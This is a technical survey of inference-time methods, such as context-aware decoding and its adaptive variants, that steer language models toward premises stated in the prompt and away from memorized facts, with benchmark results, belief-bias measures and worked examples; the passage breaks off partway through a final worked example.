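# Steering language models toward stated premises and away from memorized facts at inference time

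## Stated premises, memorized facts and how to measure which one wins

A large language model can get an answer from two places. One is its parametric knowledge, or memory, which consists of the many facts that training stores in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The other is the context, the text that the user supplies in the prompt. The two usually agree, but if a prompt begins with "The capital of France is Lyon", the context supports Lyon while memory supports Paris. Researchers call such a case a knowledge conflict. The model's source choice is whichever of the two its output follows.

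People often want a model to rely on the context instead of memorized facts. For example, a search tool may have fetched a document newer than the training data, a contract may give a common word an unusual meaning, or a logic exercise may start from a false premise. Researchers have therefore built methods that steer the model toward the context at inference time, without retraining. It is less clear how much these methods achieve, because "following the context" covers several abilities. The sentence about Lyon is enough to distinguish these abilities.

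A stated premise is a claim the model should take as given, whether or not it is true. The easiest test is whether the model can repeat one. If the prompt says "The capital of France is Lyon" and then asks "What is the capital of France?", the model can copy the answer without any reasoning. A question like "Which river runs through the French capital?" is harder because it requires inference. The right answer is the Rhône or the Saône, since Lyon has both, but neither name is in the prompt. The model has to set aside its memory that Paris is the capital while still using what it remembers about where Lyon is.

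Judging an argument is a different task. The argument "The capital of France is Lyon. Lyon lies on the Rhône. Therefore, the capital of France lies on the Rhône" is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. It is implausible because its conclusion is false in the real world. If the last line were "Therefore, Paris lies on the Seine", the conclusion would be true but would not follow from the premises. Compliance with context means giving the answer that the prompt suggests, whether or not it follows from the premises. A model that only complies would pass a repetition test, so that test cannot distinguish compliance from reasoning. The same model might well call both arguments valid.

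### From prompt to answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates which token comes next. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If Paris has a logit of 12 and Lyon has 11, Paris is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as Lyon. Adding 2 to Lyon's logit makes Lyon about 2.7 times as probable as Paris.

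Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, set out the usual account of where logits come from, using an early model called GPT-2 small. At each token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, and 12 layers revise it one after another. This running vector is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it; they add to it:

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the vector after layer l, and aˡ and mˡ are the contributions of that layer's attention block and its MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into logits. Researchers can also apply this matrix after an intermediate layer to see whether Paris or Lyon has the higher logit at that point, though the result can be misleading, especially in the early layers.

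An attention block consists of attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which move information between positions. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and copies information from there to the current position in proportion to that weight. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the answer comes from the last position, so anything earlier in the prompt can reach it only through attention. Attention therefore has to carry "Lyon" to the last position, while "Paris", which does not occur in the prompt, has to come from the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) traced the recall of facts largely to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. On their account, heads also carry the recalled fact to the end of the prompt, so heads handle both context and memorized facts.

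An engineer can intervene in three places to favour the context over memorized facts. The simplest method is to adjust the logits just before the model picks a token, which leaves the network itself unchanged. The engineer can also amplify or switch off the outputs of some attention heads, or change the model's activations by adding a vector to the residual stream during the run.

People usually add a steering vector to a model's activations, and they usually compute it by subtraction. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) ran models on a set of arguments and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the answer. They averaged the vectors for arguments that the model labelled valid and subtracted the average for those it labelled invalid. Adding the resulting vector pushes the output toward "valid",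 and subtracting it pushes the output toward "invalid".

Many methods also multiply the intervention by a number, the steering strength α, but its meaning differs between methods. When a method adds a vector, α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Bertolazzi and colleagues add their vector at its natural size, which is equivalent to α = 1. Ortu and colleagues instead multiply an attention weight by α, so α = 1 leaves the model unchanged.

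### What the standard tests count as success

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues created the test now known as NQ-Swap in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions that people had typed into Google, each with a passage that answers it, and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another entity of the same type. In the altered passage for "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, so the correct answer is Taiwan and the memorized one is Germany. A model succeeds when its output matches the substitute exactly. Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model got right with the original passage, which makes it more likely that a failure comes from a real conflict rather than ignorance. *AdaCAD* (2024), a later paper on decoding, gives the size of the set as about 4,000 items.

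They also report a memorization ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the number of original plus substitute answers. The ratio ignores all other replies, so it can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%. The ratio is 20/70, or 29%. An intervention that turns three-quarters of those original answers into nonsense, without producing any more substitute answers, lowers the ratio to 5/55, or 9%. The answer key is also imperfect. Human readers who looked for the answer in the altered passages agreed with the key 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the unaltered passages.

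MemoTrap tests whether a model will follow an instruction to end a familiar phrase with an unexpected word. One item reads 'Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow'. The model succeeds if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so guessing scores 50%. The dataset came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran and described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). GPT-4 scored below chance on MemoTrap, but that result is dated. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found that a larger reasoning budget mostly left scores unchanged or raised them. A gain on MemoTrap shows that a method helps a model follow an instruction that conflicts with a memorized phrase. It is weak evidence, if any, that the method helps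 a model accept stated premises, because the items contain no false facts.

One item from the same contest is closer to the Lyon case. The prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must then give the first digit of π. Reaching the right answer, 4, takes a tiny inference beyond repeating the text.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact's 21,919 records to test edits to a model's weights. One edit aimed to make a model treat the physicist Pierre Curie as someone who worked in medicine. An edit succeeds if it makes the false answer more probable than the true one, which is a low bar because a third answer may be more probable than either. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the true answer should remain more probable. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J directly on the false statements, 100% of the edits succeeded, but the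 share of neighbouring prompts it got wrong rose from 17% to nearly 90%.

Ortu and colleagues adapted CounterFact to test whether a model follows its context by putting the false fact in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept 10,000 items that the model answered correctly without the redefinition. With the redefinition, GPT-2 small favoured the false answer on 96% of them. Few people would credit this 117-million-parameter model from 2019 with reasoning from premises, and it only needs to copy a word from the previous sentence to give the false answer.

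In NQ-Swap, MemoTrap and this version of CounterFact, the correct answer appears word for word in the prompt, so a model can succeed by copying it. Syllogisms avoid this weakness because the model gets two premises and a conclusion and must judge whether the conclusion follows, which it cannot do by copying. Prior beliefs can still interfere with that judgment, as psychologists knew long before language models existed.

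### Belief bias in people and in models

The modern experiment goes back to Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic four problems each, written as short newspaper-like passages, and told them to assume that everything in the passage was true. Half of the conclusions followed logically and half did not, and each half included both believable and unbelievable ones. One valid argument was that nothing addictive is inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. A separate group of raters found that conclusion hard to believe, giving it 2.8 on a seven-point scale of believability.

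The students accepted 92% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 46% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 8% of the invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions. So they were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. This tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable is called belief bias.

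*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024) was the first demonstration of these effects in language models. It tested people and models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 on newly written problems that could not have been in any model's training data. On syllogisms, every model was more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The main error, as with the students, was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable.

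Another of their tasks tests whether people and models follow a stated premise. It begins "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offers two endings, that seas are bigger than puddles or that they are smaller. People and models mostly chose the ending that follows from the premise, and Lampinen and colleagues detected no significant effect of content on accuracy. The same models could therefore take one step from an absurd premise but still misjudge whether an argument was valid, so the two abilities need separate tests. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 newer models and found belief bias of under 2 points in the best and up to 46.9 in the weaker ones.

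### Four cells, one number and what the number hides

Crossing validity with plausibility gives four cells. The examples below follow Poddar and colleagues, lightly reworded.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every bird has feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | Every mammal walks; whales are mammals; so whales walk |
| Invalid | Every flower needs water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | Every insect needs oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects |

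Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as the mean of two accuracy gaps. For valid arguments, take accuracy on the plausible ones minus accuracy on the implausible ones. For invalid arguments reverse the order, because there it is the implausible conclusion that helps:

content effect = ½ × [(valid-plausible − valid-implausible) + (invalid-implausible − invalid-plausible)]

The result runs from −100 to 100 percentage points. A score of 100 means the verdict depends only on plausibility, 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and a negative value means a bias the other way. The Plymouth students score 65 points. Poddar and colleagues use a simpler subtraction, accuracy where logic and belief agree minus accuracy where they conflict, which gives the same figure if the cells are equally large. Their cells differ in size, and the implausible ones also include nonsense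 arguments about "blargs" and "zimons", so their numbers are not quite comparable with those from the formula.

A hypothetical model has accuracies of 100, 60, 70 and 100%, in the order of the next table. The gaps are 40 and 30 points, the content effect is 35 points, and overall accuracy is 82.5%. A steering method could reduce the content effect to zero in several ways.

| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Accuracy | Content effect | d′ |
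|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 82.5 | 35 | 1.88 |
| Every verdict right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | no upper limit |
| Errors spread evenly | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0 | 1.87 |
| Always "valid" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, explain for the case of syllogisms. Picture each argument as having some apparent strength. Valid arguments look stronger on average, but the two groups overlap. The reasoner answers "valid" whenever the strength exceeds a threshold, the response criterion. Discrimination is how far apart the two groups lie, whatever the threshold. The simplest measure of it is

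d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of valid arguments that the reasoner accepts, F is the share of invalid ones, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the invented model H is 80% and F is 15%, pooled over plausibility.

Only the model with every verdict right has improved its discrimination. The model that always answers "valid" has lost all of its discrimination and has in effect only lowered its criterion as far as possible. Spreading the errors evenly leaves the pooled d′ unchanged, but d′ computed separately for plausible and implausible conclusions falls from 2.85 and 2.58 to 1.87 for both (using 99% and 1% in place of 100% and 0%, where the formula breaks down). The original model could tell valid from invalid arguments rather well within each group, but it used a laxer threshold for plausible conclusions. The treatment removed the difference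 in thresholds but also made the model worse at telling valid from invalid arguments.

People seem to err in much the same way. Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability does not in general change discrimination, although it may do so for some people depending on their reasoning ability. It mainly shifts the criterion. For decades, most theories had held that believable conclusions make people reason worse, and the Plymouth data gave that impression because the students accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Whether believability mainly shifts the criterion in a given language model has to be tested, and measuring accuracy alone will not be enough.

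Another task in the contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran shows how much a criterion can change a score. Every item is a valid argument of one form: if John has a pet then he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet. The right answer is always "Yes", so most models scored near 100% or near 0%, depending on which answer they tended to give. But a tendency toward one answer cannot explain every result. Laubrock applied the same analysis to models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and found that their answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, which no choice of criterion can cause.

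### Four checks for an intervention

Reporting the accuracy in all four cells lets readers calculate the content effect, the discrimination and the criterion, and makes any drift toward answering "valid" immediately visible.

An evaluation should also include prompts with irrelevant context. If a prompt mentions that Lyon holds a festival of lights every December and then asks for the capital of France, the correct answer is still Paris. A method that makes the model answer with whatever city appears in the prompt will produce Lyon. GSM-IC already tests this kind of error in arithmetic by adding irrelevant details to school word problems.

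It helps to include prompts in which the premise and the memorized fact don't conflict. Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", and accepted either reply. A method that lowers the score on these prompts is doing damage unrelated to which source the model chooses. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts similarly check for damage to facts that the premise should not change.

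A test should also include questions whose answers follow from the premise but are not in the prompt. After "The capital of France is Lyon", a steered model may well name Lyon as the capital. If it then says the French capital is on the Seine, which runs through Paris, it has repeated the premise without using it.

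## Context-aware decoding

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposed context-aware decoding (CAD), which favours the context by adjusting only the model's logits, the scores that decoding turns into text. CAD runs the model twice, once with the context and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits.

In their leading example, the prompt contains a document that begins "Argentina won the FIFA World Cups in 1978, 1986 and 2022", followed by a question about how many World Cups Argentina has won. LLaMA, a model that Meta released in early 2023, answers "Two", partly because its training data are out of date. The document may still have made "Three" much more likely than before, but not more likely than "Two". CAD promotes tokens that the document makes more likely.

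### From mutual information to logits

Take one candidate token, and write p_with for its probability when the model sees the context and p_without for its probability when the model sees only the question. The logarithm of their ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, between the context and the token:

PMI = log(p_with / p_without)

It is positive if the context makes the token more likely, negative if the context makes it less likely, and zero if the context makes no difference. CAD multiplies the ordinary probability by the same ratio, raised to a power α:

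score = p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

Here α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual, and larger values give more weight to whatever the context changed. The scores no longer add up to 1, so each must be divided by their total.

Taking logarithms turns the score into (1 + α)·log p_with − α·log p_without. Within a single run, the softmax formula makes each token's log-probability equal to its logit minus a constant, and the constant is the same for every token. Softmax ignores anything that shifts all the scores equally, so the constants drop out and logits can replace log-probabilities:

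new probabilities = softmax[(1 + α)·logit(with context) − α·logit(without)]

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof that the two forms match exactly. After the model picks a token from the new probabilities, the program adds it to both prompts and repeats the procedure, so both runs always continue the same generated text.

The second run doubles the computation of ordinary decoding, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), which replicated CAD with α = 0.9. CAD also needs the full list of logits, which most commercial services do not provide. For this reason, Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, could not apply CAD to GPT-5.2, although they tested the model with and without context.

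Context-aware decoding also requires choosing which part of the prompt counts as context. For NQ-Swap, it is the altered passage. For MemoTrap, Shi and colleagues treated the instruction to end the quote with a given word as context, so the input to the second run was only "Better late than". In the example about the French capital, the second run's input would be the question without the sentence about Lyon.

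### A worked example

Suppose the two runs give these probabilities for the question about Argentina. The numbers are invented, and α is 1.

| | "two" | "three" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the document | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Without the document | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 6 | 2 |
| Score (first row × ratio) | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| New probability | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

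"Two" is the most likely answer both with and without the document, but CAD outputs "three" because the document made "three" six times as likely and "two" a third less likely.

A smaller α would have been enough to make "three" more likely than "two". With the document, "three" is half as likely as "two", so their log odds are −0.69. The document multiplied those odds by 9, and each unit of α multiplies them by 9 again, adding 2.20 to the log odds. The two answers therefore tie at α = 0.69/2.20, or about 0.32. Jiang and colleagues derive a general formula for this threshold. At α = 0.5, "three" has 54% of the probability.

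The last column treats thousands of tokens as one, which is accurate only if the document doubled the probability of each. If the document raised some probabilities more than others, the tokens' combined share is above 0.08 and can be far above it.

### Contrastive decoding and rare tokens

One of those other tokens might be a scrap of website boilerplate, with a probability of 0.002 with the document and 0.000001 without it. The ratio is 2,000, so the token's score is 4, more than twice the score of "three". After normalization, the boilerplate has 63% of the probability and "three" has 28%. The boilerplate token is very unlikely in both runs, and it ranks first only because one tiny probability is so much smaller than the other.

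Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) had encountered the same problem with *Contrastive Decoding*, the method that CAD descends from. Small models are more prone to repetition and to drifting off the subject, so they subtracted a small model's log-probability for each token from a large model's and preferred tokens with a large difference. One such pair was OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, and OPT-13B, with 13 billion. In one of their examples, the large model tends to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu". The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but its difference is larger than that of either word.

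However, the difference alone would have produced nonsense. In the same example, the token "NetMessage" got the highest score because its probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Li and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, which keeps a token only if the large model gives it at least a tenth of the probability it gives its top token. The same rule would fix the Argentina example. The cut-off there would be 0.06, which would remove the boilerplate and keep "three".

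Li and colleagues also pointed out that the same model can fill both roles, with less of the prompt provided in the weaker role. CAD is close to this special case. The main difference is that contrastive decoding ranks the surviving tokens by the ratio alone, while CAD also multiplies by p_with. That extra factor helps keep very unlikely tokens from winning because of a high ratio. With the "NetMessage" probabilities, CAD at α = 1 would produce a score of about 0.0001, too low to beat any sensible candidate. The factor also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so the ratio was close to 1 and did little to favor the right token. CAD would leave its score near 0.99.

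The protection weakens as α grows, because the ratio gets more weight, and Shi and colleagues' formula has no cut-off. When Jiang and colleagues ran CAD at α = 1 on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, some answers degenerated into rows of underscores or a copyright notice from a tutoring website. Exact-match accuracy fell from 83% to 25% on questions that the model could answer from memory and that came with a passage confirming the answer. *PromptCD* (2026), which subtracts the scores under one prompt from those under another, uses Li and colleagues' cut-off to prevent such failures.

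But a cut-off limits how much the context can change the model's answer. If a premise raises the probability of Lyon from 0.1% to 5% and lowers that of Paris from 95% to 90%, CAD alone at α = 1 would choose Lyon, with a score of 2.5 against 0.85. The cut-off would exclude Lyon, however, because it needs a probability of at least 9% to remain a candidate. A cut-off can also make it unclear whether the contrastive method caused an improvement. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive methods for models that handle images and found that the cut-off improved results by itself. It removed so many candidates that random sampling became almost the same as always taking the top token. This objection does not apply to Shi and colleagues' tests of knowledge conflict, which took the top token both with and without CAD.

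### Results on the first models

Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent, first under ordinary decoding and then under CAD, for four of the eight models they tested. NQ contains the unaltered questions and passages that NQ-Swap is based on.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
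| OPT-13B | 18.8 → 36.9 | 32.5 → 44.5 | 29.2 → 32.2 |
| OPT-30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

Context-aware decoding almost quadrupled LLaMA-30B's accuracy on NQ-Swap. With it, the model also scored 50.6% on MemoTrap. That is far better than guessing, which would have scored close to zero because the model had to write the requested word itself instead of choosing between two endings.

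It is less clear how much of this has to do with conflict between the passage and the model's memory. LLaMA-30B also gained 10 points on the unaltered questions, where the passage contains the true answer and any correct memory agrees with it. The model was poor at extracting answers from passages, and CAD helped with that too. FLAN-T5 11B, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, scored 73% on NQ-Swap without CAD, nearly twice LLaMA-30B's score with it. It had little room to improve, and CAD lowered its score on the unaltered questions by 3 points. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5 having been trained on NQ.

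They also tested OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and report that CAD's benefit grew with model size on both conflict tests but stayed about the same on news summaries. They attribute the growth to larger models relying more on memory. The two largest models fit this explanation only partly. Under ordinary decoding, OPT-30B follows the altered passages less often than OPT-13B, but CAD improved its NQ-Swap result by 14 points, compared with 18 for OPT-13B. Their gains on MemoTrap were nearly equal.

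CAD also improved summaries, raising LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8 on a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Another set of news articles included one about the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally. With ordinary decoding, the model called him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, but neither detail is in the passage that Shi and colleagues print. With CAD, it named two series he had appeared in, both mentioned in the passage.

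### Results on newer models

The gains on NQ-Swap have shrunk since 2023. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran CAD at α = 1 and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was right. Tao and Agrawal scored answers both by exact match and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Model | Scoring | Ordinary decoding | CAD |
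|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 47.2 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | 45.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | exact match | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | exact match | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 64.8 | 71.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | exact match | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini | 62.0 | 63.9 |

CAD lowered the exact-match scores of all three of Tao and Agrawal's models, some slightly and others clearly. The judge's scores rose slightly for the two 8-billion-parameter models and by 6 points for the largest. The two measures probably disagree in part because CAD changes the length of answers. It exaggerates the context's effect on every token's logit, including that of the token that ends the text. When Jiang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B which country has the most pyramids, at α = 1 it gave the right answer, Sudan,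 but then copied a sentence from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Exact match counts both replies as wrong, even though Llama followed the context.

Length cannot explain all of the drop in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used a judge that could accept a correct answer in different words, and CAD still lowered accuracy on the unaltered NQ questions from 67.4% to 51.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 58.8% to 52.6% for Mistral-7B. For Llama 3 8B, that 16-point loss is larger than the gain of about 9 points when the passage contradicted the model's memory. On TriviaQA, another set of ordinary questions with supporting documents, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 23.3%.

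Tao and Agrawal give an example of a real error. The question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage names Michael Gambon. The model answers "Michael Gambon" with and without the passage, but CAD produces "Richard Harris", the first actor. The Argentina example shows how this can happen. Both runs agreed on the most likely answer there too, and CAD overturned it because the document had made it somewhat less likely. That answer was wrong, but the formula can overturn a correct answer in the same way.

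Misleading passages do even more harm. Tao and Agrawal wrote passages that mention a wrong answer of the right type, such as a nearby year, without answering the question. Llama 3.1 8B got 60.4% of the questions right with no passage, 36.2% with one of these passages, and 11.4% with the passage and CAD. Several later methods are designed to limit such losses by varying α from token to token or switching the contrast off.

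### What a success implies

CAD has no effect if the two runs give every token the same probability. Shi and colleagues note this in a footnote, and it follows from the formula, since (1 + α) times a logit minus α times the same logit is the logit itself. The Dumbledore example shows that agreeing on the top answer is not enough.

For any two candidate answers, the formula comes down to

new log-odds = log-odds with context + α × shift

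where the shift is the log-odds with context minus the log-odds without it. If ordinary decoding prefers the wrong answer, the first term is negative for the right one, and CAD can reverse the order only if the shift is positive. The context must already have moved the probabilities toward the right answer. LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap rose by 28 points, so on at least 28% of the questions the altered passage had influenced the model in the right direction and the ordinary output had not shown it. (For some of these questions the influence may have concerned only where the answer should end.) That is a real finding about models of that generation. They often took in more of the context than their answers suggested.

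The same equation implies that CAD can reweight evidence already reflected in the model's predictions but cannot supply an inference the model did not make. In the earlier question about the river that runs through the French capital, if the model processes the premise about Lyon but still works out the river from Paris, the premise does not raise the probability of "Rhône" relative to "Seine", and no value of α will produce the right answer. In a longer answer, CAD might help indirectly by getting an early word right that the model then builds on, but multi-step questions need separate tests.

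A correct answer would not prove that the model had made the inference. The word "Lyon" may raise the probability of "Rhône" by association alone, and a remark about Lyon's festival of lights could have the same effect. CAD amplifies the context's influence whether it comes from inference or association.

None of these studies tried CAD on syllogisms, but its formula can be used to work out what would probably happen. The premises would be the context. The second run would see only the conclusion and the request for a verdict, so its answer would presumably reflect how believable the conclusion is. Suppose an argument is invalid but its conclusion is believable, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "valid" in both runs, and the premises subtract 1 because they do not support the conclusion. Ordinary decoding gives 0.5 and the wrong verdict, "valid". CAD at α = 1 adds the shift of −1 a second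 time, giving −0.5 and the correct verdict, "invalid". The belief bias is still 1.5, but the effect of the premises has doubled and now outweighs it. This works only if the model has detected that the conclusion does not follow. Otherwise the shift is zero, and the verdict still depends on believability. If the premises raise the log-odds of "valid" merely because they share words with the conclusion, CAD will double that effect too.

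## Decoding methods that decide when the context should win

Context-aware decoding (CAD) applies the same adjustment strength to every token, whether or not the context and the model's memory disagree. *AdaCAD* measured how much this hurts performance when they agree. It took the answers Llama 3 70B gave from memory to 500 NQ questions and substituted each one for the original answer in the passage, so the passage always supported the model's own answer. On this set, called NQ-Synth, ordinary decoding scored 88.2% and CAD at α = 1 scored 64.0%.

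Even when a passage agrees with the model's memory, it slightly shifts many token probabilities, and context-aware decoding (CAD) exaggerates all of these shifts. The correlation between the rankings of the 20 likeliest tokens before and after CAD was 0.57 without conflict and 0.56 with it, so CAD reordered the candidates about as much when there was no conflict to resolve.

This over-correction is one defect of a fixed strength. The other is that when the passage is wrong, CAD pushes the model further toward the error. Later methods use the probabilities to set the strength for each token, though most address only over-correction.

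### One scale from memory to context

Jiang and colleagues put these methods on a common scale:

q ∝ p_without^(1−τ) × p_with^τ

Here q is a token's new probability, and ∝ means that the scores must still be divided by their total. When the steering strength τ is 0, the model answers from memory alone, and when τ is 1, it decodes with the context as usual. CAD corresponds to τ = 1 + α, so its usual α = 1 gives τ = 2. Values of τ between 0 and 1 mix memory-only decoding with ordinary decoding, which CAD cannot do.

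When τ is between 0 and 1, the log-odds of any two tokens are a weighted average of their log-odds in the two runs, so if Paris is more likely than Lyon in both runs, it is more likely in every mixture. This is no longer guaranteed when τ is above 1, as in the Dumbledore example. For the same reason, a mixture can't help with the Argentina question, where "two" is more likely than "three" in both runs and only a τ above 1 can produce "three".

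### What sets the strength

COIECD, the earliest of these adaptive rules, sorts the candidate tokens into two groups. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*. They start from the idea that in natural text a word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) stays close to the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. They take each candidate's surprisal with the context, subtract the entropy of the predictions without the context, apply softmax and flag the candidates whose values fall outside a band. Flagged tokens get τ = 1 + α and the rest get τ = α. At the usual α = 1, this applies CAD to the flagged tokens and ordinary decoding to the others.

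The published formula does not quite match this description. At each step the entropy is the same for every candidate, and adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax, so the entropy cancels and the band depends only on the run with the context. At the published setting, COIECD flags the leading candidates whenever a second token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability. It also flags the least likely tokens, but these rarely matter. In effect, it applies CAD when no token is clearly the most likely given the context.

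This makes COIECD cautious. On NQ questions that Yuan and colleagues classed as free of conflict, LLaMA 2 13B scored 73.1% with ordinary decoding, 67.5% with CAD and 72.4% with COIECD. On questions with a conflict, it scored 38.5% with ordinary decoding, 40.5% with CAD and 39.9% with COIECD. The rule does little when a model confidently gives the memorized answer despite the passage. In *AdaCAD*'s tests on NQ-Swap, COIECD raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy only from 47.8% to 51.2%, while CAD reached 77.9%.

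*AdaCAD* uses both runs. It computes their Jensen–Shannon divergence by averaging the two distributions, measuring how far each one lies from the average, and taking the mean of those two distances. In bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. τ is 1 plus the divergence. With Llama 3 70B, the highest divergence within an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, so it stays well above zero even without a conflict. It was still low enough on NQ-Synth to prevent most of the damage, and the method scored 86.4% there. On NQ-Swap it scored 62.8%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary decoding and 79.6% for CAD, so it achieved less than half of CAD's gain.

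*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) combines three signals into a weight between 0 and 1, which serves as τ. The first is the Rényi divergence, another distance between the two distributions, set to be more sensitive to unlikely tokens. The second, the entropy gap, is how much the context reduces the model's uncertainty. The third, peakedness, is the difference between the two highest probabilities with the context. According to the paper's text, strong conflict and high confidence given the context push the weight toward 1, but in the printed formula a higher conflict score lowers it.

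The code that accompanies CoCoA differs again. Jiang and colleagues report that by default it fixes the weight at 0.5 and adds a full contrast term, which makes τ a constant 1.5. That would help explain how CoCoA raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 79.2%. A mixture of the runs with and without the context could hardly produce that gain, because the run without the context is not given the substitute answer. Results on TriviaQA also vary between studies. Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised the same model's score from 85.7% to 90.4%, while Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 54.4% to 39.0%.

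CK-PLUG, also from 2025, uses a signal called confidence gain, which is similar to the entropy gap. A negative gain means the context left the model less certain about a token, which CK-PLUG treats as a sign of conflict between the context and the model's memory. A single setting lets the user steer those tokens toward either one.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), can also move the answer toward either the context or memory, but it chooses the direction automatically. It compares the top token's probability with and without the context. If the probability is higher with the context, τ is 1 plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Otherwise τ is 1 minus the divergence, which moves the answer back toward memory.

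### Two tokens under five rules

Suppose a passage says that Paris is the capital of France but mentions Lyon several times. With the passage, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.80 and Lyon 0.15. Without it, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01. The ratios are 0.82 for Paris and 15 for Lyon, so CAD at α = 1 scores Paris 0.66 and Lyon 2.25, and the model answers "Lyon".

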